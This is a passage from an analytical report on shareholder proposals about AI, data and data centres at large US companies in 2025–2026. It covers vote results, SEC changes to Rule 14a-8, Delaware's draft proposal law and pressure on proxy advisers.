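The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, was one of the most successful filers of AI proposals in these two seasons. It asked Meta and Alphabet to report each year on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to train AI. The request closely followed the form of Arjuna's misinformation proposals, including the risks to "public welfare" and the demand for measures of effectiveness. According to NLPC (2025), its representative Luke Perlot argued at Meta's 2025 meeting that people don't trust companies with their data and that firms that lead on privacy gain a competitive advantage.

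Glass Lewis supported NLPC's proposal at Meta that year. It found that Meta disclosed about as much as its peers, but thought the company was developing AI so quickly that shareholders needed more information. The proposal won 9.93 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, slightly less than Tulipshare's proposal on the same ballot.

The data-centre proposals filed at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta for 2026 came from more familiar sources: the non-profit As You Sow, Trillium and two religious investors, Mercy Investment Services and Presbyterian Life & Witness. The filers asked each company how it would meet its climate commitments despite AI's growing demand for energy. Raimonde (2026) reported in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* that all three boards said they already published enough. Kelly Poole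 of As You Sow told her that the percentage of votes mattered less than the chance to warn other investors about the risks.

In 2025, As You Sow asked Meta for a plan that would lead to new renewable capacity or equivalent emissions cuts. Glass Lewis opposed that version because it wanted companies to have some latitude in meeting their climate goals.

SHARE, a Canadian investor group, raised the subject of AI with the e-commerce company Shopify. SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives reasons for pressing companies on AI that go beyond share value. It lists legal costs and customer loyalty, but also discrimination, energy prices and the need to retrain workers.

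The table shows Tulipshare's two votes beside the others. The independent figures are estimates. They assume that founders and insiders cast about 69 per cent of the votes at Meta and about 61 per cent at Alphabet, as in 2024, and 13 per cent at Amazon, as in 2025.

| Request | Meeting | All votes | Independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data and advertising (Tulipshare) | Meta, 2025 | 10.9% | 35% |
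| Report on AI training data (NLPC) | Meta, 2025 | 9.9% | 32% |
| Report on AI training data (NLPC) | Meta, 2026 | 10.2% | 33% |
| Report on AI training data (NLPC) | Alphabet, 2025 | 12.4% | 32% |
| Report on AI training data (NLPC) | Alphabet, 2026 | 12.3% | 32% |
| Report on data centres and climate goals | Amazon, 2025 | 20.1% | 23% |
| Report on data centres and climate goals | Amazon, 2026 | 18.4% | 21% |
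| Report on data centres and climate goals | Meta, 2026 | 6.9% | 22% |
| Report on data centres and climate goals | Alphabet, 2026 | 7.4% | 19% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 3.7% | 10% |
| Create an AI committee (Tulipshare) | Berkshire, 2025 | 3.6% | 7% |

With the founders' votes removed, support for the climate report was about a fifth at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The published results, which include those votes, show far higher support at Amazon than at the other two.

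### Why support fell

Tulipshare's Amazon campaign can be used to estimate the effect of the wider retreat from social and environmental proposals. Support for its warehouse audit fell by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, though the request had hardly changed. The same proportional drop would have cut average support for AI proposals from 21.4 per cent to about 15.5. It actually fell to 9.8, so on this rough comparison the retreat accounts for about half of the decline. Raimonde reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had all pulled back from such measures, and votes on that scale are hard to replace.

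Much of the rest probably comes from a change in which proposals were averaged. The 2024 figure is higher than any AI vote at Meta or Alphabet that year, so proposals at Amazon, which has no dual-class shares, must have raised it. An average across the three companies can fall because fewer of the proposals are at Amazon.

*A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) presents ISS research that used a broader definition of AI proposals and covered the whole US market. ISS found that support for these proposals had fallen with the general decline, but less sharply, except for a small number of environmental proposals. Investors were therefore unlikely to have turned against AI as a subject.

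The mix of proposals affects the comparison between 2025 and 2026 even more. Average support slipped to 7.6 per cent in 2026, but support for the repeated proposals hardly changed. NLPC's gained slightly at Meta and lost a tenth of a point at Alphabet, and the climate report lost less than two points at Amazon. However, a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon got 0.001 per cent, according to Glass Lewis. Even the least popular proposal at Meta in 2024 got 0.31 per cent, so the Amazon proposal may not have appeared on the standard voting form, or the figure may be a mistake. If Glass Lewis averaged ten proposals, leaving that one out would raise the 2026 average to about 8.4 per cent.

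Who files a proposal seems to matter much less than what it asks for. NLPC and Tulipshare have very different politics, yet their disclosure requests at Meta received vote shares within a percentage point of each other. NLPC's 2025 proposal at Berkshire, on the cost of voluntary environmental measures, won 0.8 per cent. The different subject is a more likely reason for that result than NLPC's name, though Berkshire's shareholders gave every proposal a low vote.

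Requests to change how a board organises itself did worst, as in 2024. Glass Lewis attributed this to investors' reluctance to override directors unless a proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggested that Alphabet's shareholders may have worried about overloading the audit committee. Disclosure avoids both problems because it gives investors information and leaves the board free to choose its own structure. The explanation is somewhat circular, because Glass Lewis advises many of the investors whose votes it is interpreting. But its surveys of US investors, reported in Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), found a similar difference. 65 per cent thought all companies should disclose how the board oversees AI, but only 49 per cent wanted the responsibility written into a committee charter or similar document.

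Tulipshare lost heavily at Berkshire partly because asking for a committee was an unpopular request, and partly because Berkshire's shareholders are unusually loyal. They gave the clean-energy disclosure proposal only 3.4 per cent support, so Tulipshare would probably have lost heavily there even if it had asked for a report.

### How many boards disclose AI oversight

Glass Lewis' February 2026 study of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, found that 54 per cent disclosed board oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements. Of those, 63 per cent assigned it to a particular committee, most often audit or technology, and the rest to the whole board. Forty-five per cent of the companies had an AI policy, but only 28 per cent disclosed both a policy and board oversight.

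Disclosure is much rarer among smaller companies. ISS reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245, about 8 per cent, disclosed any board oversight of AI, according to Morrison (2026). The share of S&P 500 companies that explicitly identified AI as a matter for the board rose from 3.2 per cent in 2023 to more than 20 per cent in 2025, as Mondaq's *ISS identifies early trends in 2026 proxy season* (2026) reported.

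That rise coincided with the first AI proposals, but most of it happened at companies that never received one. It amounts to at least 84 more companies, while Glass Lewis counted only nine proposals explicitly about companies' use of AI in each of 2024 and 2025, several of them at the same few companies. Some boards may have disclosed more to avoid receiving a proposal, but these figures can't show whether they did.

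Companies had other reasons to disclose. More were using AI, and lawsuits and regulatory investigations were making its risks harder to ignore. From 2025, Glass Lewis used its voting guidelines to tell companies that develop or use AI to provide "clear disclosure" of the board's role, according to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*. This guidance applied to far more companies than the AI proposals did.

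Wenger's comparison of individual companies supports the same conclusion. Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, faced no AI proposals in 2025 but described its directors' AI expertise, its ethics policy and the work of three committees. Meta faced several and disclosed much less. Wenger suggests that Lockheed's disclosure may have kept proposals away, in which case a simple comparison would reverse cause and effect.

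## The dispute over small shareholders' right to propose, November 2025 to December 2026

Six months before most of the 2026 votes, the SEC largely stopped deciding which proposals companies could leave off the ballot. On 17 November 2025 its staff announced that they would not answer most no-action requests that season. They would still answer requests claiming that state law made a proposal improper, but no company made that claim. If a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would send a letter saying they did not object, based solely on that statement.

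The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) ended the staff's remaining replies to companies on 14 August 2026. Companies must still notify the SEC and the proponent and give their reasons for excluding a proposal. The staff said they needed the time to review company filings, and that companies and proponents already had plenty of guidance.

The staff's earlier decisions also protect proponents less than before. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026) notes that, under the November statement, a company may find a reasonable basis to exclude a proposal even if the staff once refused to allow the exclusion. In July 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told companies that a subject that once counted as a significant social issue "may now be treated as ordinary".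 Apple, for example, could now try to exclude an AI proposal like the one it failed to keep off its ballot in 2024.

### What companies did without the SEC

Companies filed 48.5 per cent fewer exclusion notices in 2026 than in 2025, according to Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026), which covers meetings up to 30 June. This somewhat overstates the fall, because the 2026 count leaves out notices from before 17 November. Some observers had expected companies to exclude far more proposals. The number of proposals that reached a vote also fell, by about 12.4 per cent, because investors submitted fewer.

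Proposals that investors did submit were more likely than before to reach the ballot. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) cites ISS figures for meetings of the 3,000 or so largest US companies between January and mid-May. Companies included 76 per cent of proposals in their proxy statements, up from 63 per cent a year earlier, and omitted 17 per cent, down from 27 per cent.

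It is less clear how far submissions fell. Glass Lewis quotes a drop of "as much as 47%" from a preview of the season by As You Sow and Proxy Impact. But if the ISS percentages held for the whole season, a 12.4 per cent fall in votes would imply submissions fell by only about 27 per cent.

Amazon didn't follow the wider pattern. None of the seven proposals it sought to exclude in 2026 reached a vote, though proponents may have withdrawn some of them.

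Other companies were cautious partly because investors could sue. New York State's pension fund won a court order requiring the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to put its deforestation proposal on the ballot. AT&T settled with New York City's pension funds and held a vote on workforce diversity data, which won 28.7 per cent support. PepsiCo settled with the animal rights group PETA. Companies also won some cases. A judge agreed with UnitedHealth that a proposal about its acquisitions was too broad and would micromanage the company. In March 2026 ICCR and As You Sow sued the SEC, arguing that it had in effect changed the rule without the public consultation the law requires.

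The investors who won or settled had lawyers and money. Glass Lewis found that companies had become much less likely to challenge institutions. The proportion of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the proportion aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who files dozens of proposals a year, nearly doubled.

Companies challenged Chevedden about as often as before but mostly stopped challenging institutions. His share of the notices rose because the total roughly halved, which makes the rise weak evidence of a campaign against individuals. The proportion aimed at other individuals was stable once Glass Lewis excluded Chris Mueller, who had attracted 44 notices in 2025 and filed nothing in 2026.

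Tulipshare files through a fund, as an institution does, but its small holdings and limited cash make it more like an individual investor. A lawsuit against Apple or Amazon would have been a serious expense for it.

### The criticisms of very small shareholders

Tulipshare held about $7,000 of Amazon shares in 2023, less than one hundred-millionth of the company. Critics object, correctly, that a shareholder with so little invested has almost nothing to lose if its idea is bad, but it also has almost no votes. The proposal for a warehouse audit won 35 per cent that year because large institutions with no tie to Tulipshare agreed with it, and support fell when many of them changed their minds.

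Small shareholders have much more influence over which questions reach the ballot. Chevedden submitted 36 of the 39 proposals in 2026 on letting shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting. He and NLPC, the conservative group behind the AI training-data proposals, submitted 60 of the 71 on separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. In 2025 he submitted 35 of the 38 proposals on severance pay and on recovering executives' bonuses. He then largely dropped those subjects, and they nearly disappeared from ballots. Other shareholders can vote down a proposal they consider a waste of time, but reading it still takes time.

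All shareholders bear the cost of a proposal. In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for keeping the rule, McRitchie (2026) cites an SEC estimate that abolishing it would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, a single proposal would cost Amazon seven times what Tulipshare's stake was worth in 2023, and Tulipshare's share of that cost would be far less than a cent.

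McRitchie replies that a proposal takes up about a page in a document the company already sends out. This leaves out the time lawyers and directors spend on it, although companies choose to incur some of that expense when they fight to exclude a proposal. For a company of Amazon's size, $49,000 is trivial. Cost is a better argument against proposals at small companies, which Tulipshare has mostly left alone.

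Critics also complain that activists put social aims ahead of returns. In July 2026 Atkins urged companies not to let their meetings be used for debates "that have little or no bearing on investors' financial returns". Tulipshare makes financial arguments too, and Glass Lewis accepted one when it backed the 2025 proposal on Meta's use of data. The complaint also applies to conservatives. Groups opposed to environmental and social investing filed 40 per cent of the environmental and social proposals in 2026, up from 29.2 per cent.

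Research links some proposals to higher share prices. In a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that McRitchie cites, companies where a governance proposal passed had an abnormal return, a gain beyond what market movements would explain, of 1.3 per cent. Each change a company adopted added about 2.8 per cent to its value. McRitchie also cites an SEC staff study of proxy access, the right of some long-term shareholders to put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. The abnormal return on the announcement was 0.53 per cent, and the practice spread from six companies to about 800.

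The spread of proxy access is good evidence that proposals can change how companies behave. But these studies covered shareholders' rights, and the first covered proposals that passed. Tulipshare's proposals on warehouses, data and an AI committee all failed, so the studies can't show whether those proposals would have made shareholders richer or poorer.

Low turnout among retail investors is a more direct problem for Tulipshare's original idea. Crozier and colleagues, who work for Innisfree, a firm that helps companies win shareholder votes, say that retail investors tend to side with management "if they vote at all". Exxon has taken advantage of this tendency by inviting retail investors to give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every future meeting. Tulipshare responded with its pledge service, which could raise turnout among people who already supported a campaign, but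 raising turnout among retail investors in general would probably help boards more than campaigners.

Tulipshare also had a commercial reason to seek publicity. Its brokerage earned commission on trades, and a fight with Apple or Amazon advertised the business. This gave it an incentive to choose famous companies and subjects in the news, whether or not a small shareholder could achieve much there. That is a good reason to be sceptical of Tulipshare's claims of success, but it matters less in judging the proposals themselves, because the institutions that voted for them earned nothing from its commissions. The publicity had not built a large business by the end of 2024.

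### The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. Under *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), release 34-106383, state law and companies' own governing documents would determine when a company must print a shareholder proposal.

The main argument is about the legal basis of the rule, Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC regulate how companies and investors ask shareholders for their votes. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that this does not allow the SEC to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that only Congress could give it that power. He denies that the plan is an attempt to silence shareholders. He thinks a federal rule has held back state law, and that states competing to attract companies will now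 develop their own rules.

The SEC also gives reasons that would apply even if it had the authority. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), says that many of the rule's original justifications have proved unfounded or are weaker today, and that investors use the rule to influence companies in unintended ways. The economic case rests largely on the $39.6 million in savings. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule, so its figures can't show that abolition would leave shareholders better off overall.

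The same release would weaken shareholders' obvious alternative, which is to present a proposal at the meeting and campaign for votes at their own expense. Most shareholders vote in advance by returning a card that authorises management to vote on their behalf. Under the plan, management could use those shares to vote on a proposal that it had left out of the proxy statement. It would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it intended to vote and put a box on the card for withholding permission, but it could still vote the shares of anyone who overlooked the box. At present a proponent can prevent this by giving notice in time and asking the holders of enough shares for their votes.

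The threat of a separate campaign had just worked against BJ's. When the company tried to exclude a climate proposal from Trillium, an asset manager, Trillium announced that it would present the proposal at the meeting anyway, along with several others on governance. BJ's then agreed to print the climate proposal. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the SEC intends the change to reduce this kind of pressure.

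Groups on both the left and right opposed the plan. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on environmental issues, urged the SEC to withdraw it. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, did the same and said it strongly opposed the plan. The campaign group Better Markets told the SEC that decades of court rulings supported the rule (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes*, 2026). Steve Milloy, who runs the conservative Free Enterprise Project, wrote in *SEC’s short-sighted shareholder proposal move could lock in left’s corporate gains* (2026) that the plan would "lock in left-wing shareholder activist gains" and leave conservatives at the mercy of state laws that favour management. NLPC, which submitted 28 governance proposals in 2026 on top of its AI proposals, would lose the same route to the ballot.

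The Shareholder Rights Group, which represents shareholders who file proposals, opposes abolishing the rule but has itself petitioned the SEC for reforms. McRitchie says that some supporters of abolition want Congress to pass a federal law on shareholder proposals.

The public comment period closed on 20 November 2026. By early December the SEC had not taken its final vote, which could come before the 2027 proxy season. Companies must follow Rule 14a-8 until a rescission takes effect. Experts quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) said a lawsuit could challenge the rescission and put it on hold.

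### Would Tulipshare qualify in Delaware?

Many of the largest US companies, Amazon among them, are Delaware corporations, so a great deal would depend on that state's law. Delaware has never said expressly whether shareholders have a right to put a non-binding proposal in a company's proxy materials. On 9 November 2026 the group of lawyers that drafts most changes to its corporate law published a draft that would create one. Hunter (2026), in *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game*, sets out the terms:

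- The right would cover only listed companies worth at least $30 billion, and newly listed companies would be exempt for five years.
- A proponent would need to have held $250,000 of stock for a year. Alternatively, a proponent and up to nine co-filers could qualify with $1 million between them.
- A company would have to print three proposals at most, depending on its size.

None of the Amazon holdings Tulipshare has documented would be large enough for it to submit a proposal alone under Delaware's requirement. Its fund confirmed that it had more than $25,000 of Amazon stock when it filed for the 2025 meeting. That was enough under the federal rule but only about a tenth of what Delaware would require. Its $7,000 stake in 2023 would have had to be about 36 times larger to qualify.

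Co-filing is more realistic. If Tulipshare contributed $25,000, nine partners would need to supply the other $975,000, or about $108,000 each. A pension fund could do that easily, but one with $250,000 of Amazon stock would not need Tulipshare.

Tulipshare could also try to raise more money. It once had about 5,000 investors, and $50 of Amazon stock from each would total $250,000. But a single fund would have to own the shares for a year, and US private funds generally can't admit thousands of small investors.

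Even an eligible shareholder might not get a proposal onto the ballot. Amazon would have had to drop at least five of the eight shareholder proposals on its 2025 ballot.

The draft would take effect only if the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8. Comments are open until 8 January 2027, and the drafters hope to have the law in place before the 2028 season. If the SEC rescinds the rule before the law is in place, shareholders of Delaware companies could face a season in which neither federal nor state law clearly gives them a right to put proposals on the ballot. Delaware's law would not help shareholders of Apple, a California corporation, or Microsoft, a Washington one.

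Texas has already gone further, with a 2025 law that lets eligible companies require proponents to hold $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the voting shares, whichever is less, for six months. Proponents must also send their material to the holders of 67 per cent of the voting shares.

### Public letters and proxy advisers

Proponents who get onto the ballot now also have a harder time reaching the institutions whose votes they need. Since January 2026, SEC staff have objected, citing abuses, when shareholders voluntarily file a notice of exempt solicitation, the kind of public letter that Arjuna Capital and Open MIC used in their AI campaigns. Small shareholders can still publish letters on their own websites, but they lose a free place among a company's official filings. Large shareholders must still file these notices in some cases. WilmerHale reports that a second SEC proposal from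 September 2026 would abolish the notices for everyone.

Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single set of standard recommendations in 2027. Clients will instead use their own policies or choose among four perspectives, which Crozier and colleagues describe as focused on sustainability, financial returns, governance and support for management. Glass Lewis could then favour a Tulipshare proposal under one perspective and oppose it under another. With a single recommendation, Tulipshare could tell undecided investors that Glass Lewis supported its proposal, though that support was never enough to win. The governance perspective will broadly resemble the present policy, so some clients may notice little difference.

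ISS has not announced a similar end to its standard recommendations. It has introduced a research service that leaves them out, for investors who want to decide for themselves. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have said they will stop relying on outside advisers, and JPMorgan has built an AI system to help it vote.

Governments are putting pressure on the advisers as well. The table gives the position in mid-2026.

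| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Presidential order for closer scrutiny of proxy advisers | Issued in December 2025 |
| Texas law on disclosing when advice rests on non-financial factors | Blocked by a court while the case continues |
| Indiana and Kansas laws on disclosing non-financial reasons for opposing management | Enacted; ISS and Glass Lewis are suing |
| Federal Trade Commission investigations into competition | Open |
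| Three bills in Congress to regulate advisers | Introduced, not passed |

The advisers' one important success so far came in July 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that voting advice is not a "solicitation" under the proxy rules and struck down rules the SEC had made for advisers in 2020.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also changed how they vote. In 2026 each had two separate teams voting its shares instead of one. Innisfree has found that the two teams at a firm often vote the same way, so the split has made little difference so far. If their policies diverge, a proponent could win some of BlackRock's votes without persuading both teams.
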